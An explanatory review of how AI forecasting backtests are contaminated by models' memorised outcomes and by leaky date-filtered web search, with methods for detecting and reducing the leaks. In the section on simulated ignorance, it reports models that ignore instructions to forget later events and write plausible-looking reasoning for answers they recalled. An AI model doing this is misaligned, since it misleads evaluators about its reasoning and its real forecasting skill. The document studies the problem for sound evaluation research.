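| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | June to November 2026 | 600 | 7.5 points |
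| Imaginary new model | September 2026 | October and November 2026 | 200 | 13.0 points |

A tester who wants to rank all five models has to use the 200 questions from October and November, because only those come after every cutoff. The tester could use all 1,600 for GLM-5.3, but scores on different sets of questions don't show which model is better. If the tester uses release dates instead of cutoffs and the new model came out on 1 December, there are no usable questions.

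Long questions are harder to find for a backtest. A six-month question can be fair to Claude Opus 5 only if it opened in June or later, so almost none have resolved by 1 December. FutureSearch puts the practical limit of a backtest with current models at a few months, because going back a year would require an older, weaker generation of models.

Question sets expire for the same reason. Liptay and colleagues noted that by April 2026, the questions in the first *Bench to the Future*, released the previous June, were older than most leading models' training cutoffs. They had already found that Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use later knowledge when answering their own questions from October 2025. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, which is called simulated ignorance, doesn't reliably solve this.

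### Filtering each pair of model and question

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) discard fewer questions by choosing them separately for each model. They paired 120 questions with six models and removed every pair in which the question opened before the model's knowledge cutoff, which left 525 of the 720 pairs. Their rule is stricter than Ma and colleagues' condition, which would admit a question that opened in June and resolved in December for a model with an August cutoff.

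The filter made a large difference for GPT-5.4, whose cutoff was August 2025. Working from memory alone, it answered 69.2% of all 120 questions correctly (83), but only 52.7% of the 55 that passed the filter (29). So it got 54 of the 65 excluded questions right, or 83%. Some of that gap may be because the older questions were easier, but memory probably explains most of it.

Filtering by pair works well for comparing a model with itself, because the model answers the same questions each time. Across the 525 pairs, giving the models search tools limited to earlier articles raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. The method works badly for ranking models, because they may answer different questions. Gemini 3 Pro, with a cutoff of January 2025, scored 66.7% from memory on 108 questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.7% on only 55 of them. A fair ranking of the six models would have to use the 55 questions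 that are clean for all of them, and with so few, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points.

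## Can a model be kept from using what it remembers?

Testers could keep using old questions if a model could answer them as if it had never read about the outcomes. No instruction has reliably made a model do this, and methods for detecting or subtracting memorised outcomes only partly work. Training a model only on text from before a chosen date works, but models built this way are small and much weaker than the ones people use for forecasting.

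### What models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) questioned GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, about economic history. Given only the name of a series and a date, it produced the exact level of the S&P 500 on some days, unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point, and precise quarterly GDP growth rates. It also matched front-page headlines to their dates almost perfectly. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods.

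In a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), *Total Recall?*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s. They asked ten times for each quarter and averaged the answers. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points:

| Decade | Inflation | Unemployment | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
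| 1950s | 1.46 | 0.36 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1980s | 0.91 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 2010s | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For GDP and industrial production, the model recalled booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. Its errors roughly doubled in the year before its knowledge cutoff of April 2024, perhaps because people had not yet written much about the most recent months.

The model also blended first and revised figures. When Crane and colleagues asked for fully revised GDP growth, its answers most closely matched a mixture of 59% of the revised figure and 41% of the first one. When they asked for the first figure, the closest mixture was 66% first and 34% revised.

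Crane and colleagues also told the model to use no information from after the quarter in question. They then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If the instruction worked, the two should be unrelated. They found no relationship in a simple comparison, but after adjusting for recent and expected growth, they found one within each of two shorter periods. When the next quarter was surprisingly strong, the model also remembered the current quarter as stronger. They treat this as preliminary evidence.

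Lopez-Lira and colleagues explain why memory is a problem for backtests. If a model has seen the outcome, an accurate forecast could come from skill or from recall, and the forecast alone does not show which. A poor forecast does not prove that the model is unaware of the outcome either, because the model may be imitating a less informed forecaster.

The problem does not affect every task. The company names in a 2007 article about housing are the same whatever happened in 2008. But a model that has read about the financial crisis may judge differently how optimistic the article sounds.

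### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy to try is simulated ignorance, which needs only an instruction in the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in particular quarters exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its real knowledge cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though that figure covers only a handful of quarters.

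Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 477 resolved yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the models, so every model could have read the answers. The other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model could have. Each model answered each question three times, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

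Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where a difference of 0.111 in the Brier score remained. Wars and elections get far more news coverage than company results, which may make their outcomes harder to suppress.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, then used GPT-4o to check the reasoning for contradictions and references to anything after the cutoff. GPT-4o agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample of 36. The table compares the three models trained to reason at length with the other six. A larger gap means a larger remaining advantage on the older questions.

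| Models | Gap, direct answer | Gap, step-by-step answer | Reasoning free of later facts | Reasoning free of logical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning models wrote slightly cleaner explanations but benefited more from what they had memorised. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training rewarded both correct answers and explanations that appeared to follow instructions, so the models learned to write plausible arguments for answers they already had. They did not test this, and another possible cause is that reasoning models remember more. Either way, a tester can't rule out memorisation by reading a model's explanation.

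Some violations of the instruction were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification votes. It could not have memorised the answer to another question, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. There it reasoned that about one country signs each month and gave 67%, but no country signed that month.

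### Could the later questions simply be harder?

If the later questions were harder, the models would score worse on them even if they had memorised nothing. To check this, Li and colleagues compared Metaculus forecasters' scores on the two sets, using only predictions from each question's first two weeks. The forecasters' Brier scores were 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011, which is far smaller than the gaps in the table.

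Some of the remaining 52% could come from models that followed the instruction, and the human comparison doesn't rule this out. All the older questions resolved within 15 months of the pretended date of 1 January 2023, while the later ones resolved at least two years after it. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting further ahead on the later questions and should do worse on them. The people forecast each question when it opened, so they didn't have this disadvantage.

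Comparing models on identical questions avoids both problems. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's September 2024 cutoff but within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have memorised, scoring 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek-V3.2's lead on the late-2024 questions was not due to better forecasting.

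The two models also got worse at different times, whereas harder questions would have affected both at once. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025.

This is strong evidence of temporal leakage, although the size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence comes from two models and one quarter. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have known the autumn's news without knowing the outcome of every question. Using that news would still break the instruction to use nothing after January 2023.

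### Hiding names and dates

A tester can remove the clues that would trigger a model's memory instead of telling it to forget. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a language model to strip company names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. One masked transcript mentioned delayed shipments, a large order and a change in tax law, but no names or figures. GPT-4o correctly identified it as a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018.

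It also identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls by each of the seven largest US technology companies. For Apple, it got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time. Stronger masking might prevent this, but it would also remove evidence that a forecaster needs. If the model then forecast badly, the tester could not tell whether it lacked skill or information.

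### Asking for the outcome without the evidence

Since memory is hard to suppress, several researchers try to measure it. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) give a model a company's name and a date and ask whether its share price rose or fell that day, allowing only the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". Before the model answers, they read off the probability it assigns to each word. Lookahead propensity is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down". For example, if the model assigns 0.62 to "up", 0.28 to "down" and 0.10 to "unknown", its lookahead propensity is 0.90.

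The prompt contains no news, so a model that predicts a rise or fall in a share price is either drawing on its training data or guessing. On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

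Across all the companies in the study, the average lookahead propensity for 2020 was about 0.88. The model's training data end in December 2023, and its lookahead propensity stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, so the measure responds to what is in the model's training data.

A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the forecast as

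forecast = m + γ × L × e,

where m is what the evidence supports, L is the lookahead propensity and e is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. The model's tendency to let its memory affect its forecasts is γ. If γ is above zero, forecasts should be more accurate where L is high. Gao and colleagues test this with a regression that allows the link between forecast and outcome to vary with L.

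The first test used 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023, which the model rated as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A rating one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When L was one standard deviation above average, that difference was 0.067 points larger, an increase of about a third. In a second test, the model predicted companies' capital spending from earnings calls. The same rise in L strengthened its forecasts by about 12%.

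The method shows whether memory affected the forecasts but not by how much. The extra accuracy could also have another cause, because lookahead propensity was highest in years of heavy news coverage such as 2020, when headlines may have been more informative about the next day's prices. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappeared in 2024, but lookahead propensity was almost zero for every company that year, so the regression could hardly have detected one.

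A model may answer "unknown" about an event it remembers, as GPT-4o did with the Biden–Xi meeting until the prompt gave it a later cutoff date. The method also needs the probabilities of individual words, which some providers don't reveal.

### Changing the date

Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev of the Bank of Russia propose another check in *Fake Date Tests*. They give a model the same economic figures in two prompts with different dates, one 15 May 2005 and the other 15 February 2030. In both, they tell the model that the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%, ask for the interest rate a year later, and forbid it to use any knowledge from after May 2002. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases and should give similar forecasts.

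The test used Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and covered three quantities and 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed for all three quantities. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020.

The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Given the real date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than when given a fake date in 2030. With the fake date, they put more emphasis on inflation.

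In a second version, the prompt allows the model to use any information up to the date of the forecast. When forecasting from 2021, a model may then use the fact that a pandemic struck in 2020, but a forecaster facing a new situation has no such background in its weights. A difference between the two forecasts can mean that the model used information from after the forecast date, or that it had unusually much information about the situation at that date. Either would make the backtest look better than the model's forecasts of new events. All three models failed this version too.

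A model can fail the first version without using knowledge of later events, because the three-year restriction also covers events that a real forecaster would have known about. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of answers and found that the models mostly referred to events of this kind. Explicit references to events after the forecast date were rare. In one, Qwen3 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009 in an inflation forecast from August 2008.

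A model may also respond to the date for reasons unrelated to memory. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, so part of the difference between forecasts for two prompt dates came from comparing different months, such as May and February. Large differences remained when both dates had the same calendar month.

A model could also pass by using forbidden knowledge equally under both dates, since its forecasts would then match. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore treat a failure as a serious warning and a pass as weak reassurance.

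### Checking each claim in the explanation

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the model's stated reasons instead. They split these reasons into factual claims and search for the date each claim first became public. They count a claim as leaked if that date is after the information cutoff.

They also estimate how much each claim affected the forecast, because a leaked fact matters little if it didn't change it. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The model repeats the forecast with different subsets of the claims, and a claim's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast from adding that claim, taken over every order in which the claims could be added.

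Suppose an explanation has two claims. Claim A alone moves the forecast score by 0.2, claim B alone moves it by 0.1, and together they move it by 0.4. If A comes first, it adds 0.2. If it comes second, it adds 0.3. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.25, and B's is 0.15. The final measure, Shapley-DCLR, is the leaked claims' share of the total:

Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim leaked and 0 if it did not. If only A leaked, the result is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. An explanation with 15 claims has 32,768 subsets, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample.

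They tested the measure on 1,942 old questions that the models could have memorised and 827 newer ones that they could not. With only an instruction to respect the information cutoff, Qwen3.5-35B scored 5.2% on the old questions and 0.6% on the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.0% and 0.2%. The measure therefore rises when memorisation is possible and gives few false alarms.

Their system TimeSPEC uses the same checks to produce forecasts. The model searches for evidence dated before the information cutoff and writes a draft forecast. A checker removes claims that were not yet public, the model searches again to replace them, and the checker examines the new draft. A final step makes the forecast from the question and the approved claims. The table gives the leaked share of the reasoning and the Brier score on the old questions:

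| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2%, Brier 0.195 | 2.7%, Brier 0.132 | 1.0%, Brier 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review, no search | 1.6%, Brier 0.201 | 1.7%, Brier 0.132 | 0.8%, Brier 0.160 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, Brier 0.161 | 1.0%, Brier 0.126 | 0.8%, Brier 0.161 |

Self-review reduced the leaked claims but barely changed the Brier scores. The leaked claims may have had little effect on the forecasts, or the model's memories may have influenced the forecasts without appearing in the explanations. Li and colleagues' results make the second possibility hard to dismiss, and Shapley-DCLR can't detect that influence because it measures only what the model writes down.

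The final step of TimeSPEC has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues restrict the text the model receives, but the same model still reads it with the same memory.

In their stock-market test, they told Qwen3.5-35B that it was 1 December 2019 and asked it to rank groups of five companies by their returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. On a scale where random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, the model scored 0.704 with only the date instruction, and 26% of its reasoning had leaked. TimeSPEC reduced the score to 0.613 and the leaked share to 12.2%.

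Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.613 is what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. This is doubtful, because by their own measure about an eighth of the reasoning still contained leaked information. A model that remembers which companies collapsed can also select true facts from 2019 that point to the correct outcome.

Removing leaked claims did not lower the score on 100 US Supreme Court cases. It was 0.818 with TimeSPEC and 0.815 with the date instruction alone, probably because the arguments and earlier rulings were already good evidence. TimeSPEC raised the score for estimates of basketball players' salaries from 0.635 to 0.695 by replacing remembered contracts with comparable earlier ones.

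### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026) present in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tries to remove the influence of memory while the model generates its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. FinCAD runs the model twice at each step. One run sees the financial data for the decision. The other gets no data and a prompt designed to make the model recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the scores:

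adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

FinCAD's adjusted score equals the score with data plus α times the difference between that score and the score from memory alone. Suppose "buy" leads "sell" by 2 points with the data, a probability of 88%, and by 3 points from memory alone. With α at 1, the adjusted lead is 2 + (2 − 3) = 1 point, and the probability of "buy" falls to 73%. If the lead from memory alone had been only 1 point, the adjusted lead would have risen to 3 points, because FinCAD counts the extra point as an effect of the data.

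The strength α varies by company and date. To set it, FinCAD has the model complete a sentence about whether the company's share price rose or fell after a given date. α goes up if the model is more confident than usual about that company, and is zero if it is less confident. If the model rates Nvidia highly on every date, that is a general opinion, which FinCAD tries to preserve.

Li, Wang and Ma tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, or weights. Each model traded one share at a time, starting with $100,000. The table shows what Qwen2.5-14B had at the end of a backtest covering 2010 to 2020:

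| Share | Buying and holding | Model without FinCAD | Model with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1,379,000 | $1,089,000 | $237,000 |
| Microsoft | $654,000 | $652,000 | $255,000 |
| Apple | $1,106,000 | $982,000 | $806,000 |
| Netflix | $4,075,000 | $2,572,000 | $1,491,000 |
| Amazon | $1,355,000 | $1,237,000 | $889,000 |

FinCAD reduced the final amounts by an average of 45.4%, and by 67.1% for the most affected of the five models. In 2025, after every model's knowledge cutoff, it left Qwen2.5-14B's results unchanged for three shares and slightly improved them for the other two. The correction therefore had a large effect only where memory could have helped.

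A lower return does not prove that FinCAD removed a memory, because any interference that made the model hold these shares less often would also have reduced its profit. The uncorrected model earned less than an investor who bought and held each share, so it clearly was not trading on remembered daily prices, and at most it remembered that these companies had done well.

A better test is whether the corrected backtest predicts later performance. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their risk-adjusted returns from trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, once for 2010–2020 and once for 2025. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, averaged 0.779 without correction and 0.846 with FinCAD. Replacing company names with placeholders reduced it to 0.547, and a stricter instruction to ignore the future to 0.482. With only eleven models and one later year, the improvement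 from FinCAD could easily be due to chance.

FinCAD can also make a model worse at other tasks. Four of the five models' scores changed little on average across five general tests, but DeepSeek-7B lost 21.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. The method also needs the model's scores for every possible next token, which companies selling access to the leading models generally don't provide.

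### Models that never saw the future

A point-in-time model avoids the problem because its training text stops at a chosen date. Songrun He, Linying Lv and colleagues trained the ChronoGPT series, with yearly knowledge cutoffs starting in 1999. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions that can follow instructions. The 1999 version was pretrained and instruction-tuned only on text available by that year, so a researcher can test it on more than two decades of later events.

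Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models on FineWeb, a filtered collection of English web pages. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, compared with ChronoGPT's 1.5 billion, and was trained on a trillion tokens, about 140 times as much text as ChronoGPT. They trained it on the text in date order and saved a copy after each year's text from 2013 to 2024, so a single training run produced twelve models with different knowledge cutoffs.

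Kelly and colleagues relied on FineWeb's dates for the web text. The examples that taught the model to follow instructions had no dates, so the researchers removed any that mentioned events after the cutoff, which left 660,421 of the original 742,055. Most of these were about computer code, mathematics or following precise directions, so they were unlikely to mention news. But people or other models wrote them years after the earliest cutoffs, and a filter that looks for references to events could have missed subtler hints of what happened later.

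*DatedGPT* (2026) introduces another series of point-in-time models and checks them after training by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next word, on text from different years. For the version with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began rising around 2020 and kept rising. If a lot of text from after the cutoff had slipped into training, the rise would probably have started later or been less clear.

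Kelly and colleagues compared the 2024 version of their model with ordinary models on seven standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | 1.5 billion | 43.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
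| Kelly and colleagues, 2024 version | 4 billion | 72.2 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B (no date limit) | 1 billion | 62.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B (no date limit) | 4 billion | 76.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |
| LLaMA-7B (no date limit) | 7 billion | 76.0 | 72.1 | 66.1 |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. The table supports this for HellaSwag, but on average their model only matches an ordinary model a quarter of its size, and it trails Gemma-3-4B by 27 points on school science. The comparison also uses their most fully trained version. The 2013 version was trained on much less text, because training followed date order. All the models in the table are far smaller than those that lead forecasting benchmarks.

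They also tested whether the models were useful for investing. For each year from 2014 to May 2020, the version from the previous December converted news articles into lists of numbers, and a statistical method used those numbers to choose a portfolio of shares. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was about 0.7 for the basic ChronoGPT and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the larger models. Portfolios based on the final version, which had read text from the whole period, did about as well as those based on the yearly versions.

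*DatedGPT* reports a larger benefit from later knowledge. It compares portfolios chosen by model versions that had read nothing from the year of the headlines with those chosen by the latest version. Average returns rose from 28.3 to 33.0 hundredths of a percentage point for DatedGPT's instruction-following model, and from 29.6 to 32.7 for Kelly and colleagues' basic model. Part of that rise may come from later versions' extra training rather than from remembered outcomes.

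*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* suggests estimating the bias in other models by comparing them with a ChronoGPT model of similar size. That comparison has the same difficulty, because the ordinary model may score higher through better general ability as well as memory.

Old text can also mislead a model if it covers too long a period. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. NoLBERT was trained only on text from 1976 to 1995 to avoid mixing such meanings.

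The main advantage of point-in-time models in a forecasting test is that they can answer questions spanning years, while an ordinary backtest covers only a few months. A model whose training data ends in December 2013 can answer a five-year question that resolved in 2018, and the grader can score it immediately. But the score measures the 2013 model's skill, so a developer can't use it to learn how well Claude Opus 5 forecasts five years ahead.

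## How else can the answer reach the forecaster?

A model that has not memorised an outcome can still learn it from the test. It may find a page that reports the outcome while searching for evidence, and date limits on ordinary search engines often fail to prevent this. It may also infer the answer, without searching, from the fact that the question has already resolved. On a badly chosen set of questions, a forecaster can score perfectly by always answering yes.

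### An audit of date-limited search

In many backtests the model searches the live web, with the search engine set to return only pages dated before the information cutoff. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this filter works on Google and DuckDuckGo. They used 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set each question's cutoff to the day it opened. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the researchers downloaded about 100 pages from each engine.

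OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 (no relevant information from after the cutoff) to 4 (the page gives the answer). Its grades matched those of human graders on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The table shows the share of questions for which the search returned at least one page of each kind:

| At least one page with | Google | DuckDuckGo |
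|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (grade 1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint or more (grade 2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue or more (grade 3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer (grade 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained something from after the cutoff. On Google the share was 46% for questions with a 2021 cutoff and 27% for those with a 2025 cutoff, probably because pages returned for older questions have had longer to change.

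To see how much this matters, El Lahib and colleagues gave the Google pages to gpt-oss-120b and asked it for forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and at least one page gave the answer to each.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with nothing from after the cutoff | 73.5 | 0.242 |
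| Only pages graded 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Only pages graded 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages graded 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaked pages more than halved the Brier score, but the model still got some questions badly wrong. With pages graded 3 or 4, the median score was 0.014, so a minority of bad forecasts accounts for most of the mean of 0.108.

The inflation in a whole backtest would be smaller, because these 93 questions were the ones with a page that gave the answer. If leaks improve the score by 0.134 on 41% of questions and do nothing on the rest, the average improves by about 0.055. That is still nearly three times the gap between the agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Liptay and colleagues' test. The true figure could be higher or lower, partly because the experiment gave the model the leaked pages separately, while a real agent would find them mixed in with clean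 ones. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

Some search tools may leak less. News articles, for example, probably change less after publication than databases do. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave models summaries of 30 news articles per question, retrieved with a service called AskNews. The author collected the articles for 334 Metaculus questions after the questions had resolved, and for a smaller set on the day each question opened. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly, but the sets contained different questions, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden a modest leak.

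### How later information gets past a date limit

The most obvious route is a page that its owner keeps updating. One of the audited questions, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that went online in 2017 but, by the time of the audit, listed launches through 2023.

Share prices are an even clearer case. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that Yahoo Finance keeps Apple's price history at one address and adds each new trading day. A search engine may give that address an old date, but its preview of the page can include the newest prices. When Chai and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for Apple's highest price on 23 January 2026 and let it search the web freely, it gave the exact price, $249.41, in all three attempts.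 With later information filtered out, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

A web page can reveal later events even when its main article does not. For the North Korea question, Google also returned a 2016 article that contained nothing from after the cutoff, but the page's "related articles" section described a missile launch in December 2023.

Some pages carry the wrong date. El Lahib and colleagues list a page that a search returned for a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024. The page was marked as last updated in 2020 and, judging by its web address, was a guide to the candidates in that year's US election, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Chai and colleagues found a page dated April 2019 whose preview named the film that led the US box office in mid-March 2026. Checking the printed date would not catch either page. *The Corroboration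 Illusion* (2026) uses 17.4 million news articles collected by a web crawler between June 2024 and September 2025, and their publication dates run from 1995 to 2029.

A page can also give the answer by leaving something out. A question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that included no such war, so a reader can infer that the answer is no. This inference is reliable only if the timeline is complete, so El Lahib and colleagues never graded this kind of page above 3.

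Ranking is the hardest route to block. A search engine that returns only pages from 2019 still ranks them with today's software, which has learned from later events what people look for. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, and got an article on how the Electoral College works. That date had no strong connection with US politics until a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned a fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old Barcelona footballer among the top five results. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", which has no such association, and got ordinary results.

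Even if every page in these examples were old and accurate, the forecaster could still learn something from their order. Paleka and colleagues treat the examples as strong hints of such leaks, not proof, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2019 to compare. The audit didn't count ranking leaks, since a page with only old information got a grade of 0 however the engine chose it. It still gives some reassurance, because the model scored about the same with those pages (0.242) as with none (0.244), so any information in the ranking was of little use to it.

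### Checking every result

Because dates are unreliable, testers often add a second language model as a filter, as Ma and colleagues did. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent with four layers of protection:

1. The Brave search engine returns only pages dated before the cutoff.
2. Gemini 3 Flash reads each result and drops those with later information.
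3. Tools that fetch data series stop at the cutoff date.
4. The software blocks links in the question itself, because a question copied from a prediction market may link to a page that now shows the result.

The third layer still lets through later revisions of earlier figures.

Afterwards a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, checked 2,272 of the search results. It found information from after the date limit in 341 of them (15%), even though Brave had applied that limit. Gemini had removed 320 of those. The other 21 were 1.5% of the results the agent saw, close to the 1.37% that Ma and colleagues measured for a similar filter.

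This leak is much smaller than the one in the Google audit, but a single page can give an agent the answer. The 21 results affected 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the agent searched the web. The agent saw about 18 results per question. If each had an independent 1.5% chance of leaking, an agent that read 100 per question would find at least one leak on 78% of its questions. If the leaks had revealed the answers to all 14 questions, and the gain per question were as large as in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, the average score on the 76 questions would have improved by about 0.025. The real effect is probably smaller, since a result can mention a later event without answering the question.

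The protection also removed a lot of legitimate evidence. Gemini dropped 577 of the results that Grok labeled clean, or 30% of them. It removed one page about typical June weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. Grok made mistakes too, and no person checked its labels. It flagged a report on Ethiopia because the page linked to a later report, although the text had nothing from after the cutoff.

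Chai and colleagues measured how much a filter changes an agent's score on 61 resolved questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark that publishes new questions every week. Five models answered the questions with unrestricted web search and again with a filter on both the search results and the pages they opened. The models scored 48 to 69 out of 100 without the filter and 23 to 35 with it. The drop was largest on the hardest questions, which were mostly about exact quantities. Filtered search still helped, since the same models scored only 10 to 15 with no search.

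Chai and colleagues labelled samples of the filter's decisions by hand. Of the items it should have blocked, the filter had missed 2 of 26 search results and none of 41 full pages. It had also blocked 14 of 109 harmless pages. They set it to block when in doubt because an agent can look for another page if it loses a good one, but it stops thinking about the question once it sees the answer.

Filters can bias a score in either direction. Chai and colleagues give their filter the true answer, and it blocks pages that strongly imply that answer. For a question about whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, it blocked a *Variety* article that correctly predicted the nomination two days before the announcement. A wrong prediction would probably have passed, so the remaining evidence can be more misleading than what people had at the time, and the agent's score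 can come out too low. Paleka and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an article first suggests the wrong outcome and its publisher later adds the real one. The filter removes the whole article, so the agent avoids a mistake that a forecaster at the time might have made.

The agent can also notice the filter. When Chai and colleagues' software blocks a page, the agent sees a notice that access is restricted and could guess that the page held the answer. Blocked search results disappear without a notice.

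Scores from filtered search did agree well with scores on one week's live questions, with a correlation of 0.92 across 11 runs. But the runs came from only five systems, three of which Chai and colleagues ran three times each, so this is weaker evidence than 11 independent systems would give.

### Searching a stored collection

El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing date-limited search with frozen corpora, although they did not test one. A frozen corpus prevents most of the leaks above because a page stored on 1 June can't contain an update from July. *The Corroboration Illusion* dates each article by when the crawler fetched it rather than by the publisher's date. Its check of 10,000 retrieved articles found none from after the cutoff. The drawback of this rule is that an article becomes available only once the crawler reaches it, which may be some time after people first read it.

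Storing enough material is expensive. FutureSearch collected about 15 million pages for its set of 1,500 questions. An archive built for other purposes is cheaper but covers fewer of the questions. Ye and colleagues kept only 216 of 3,427 resolved Polymarket questions, partly because Reddit users had not discussed many of the others in enough detail.

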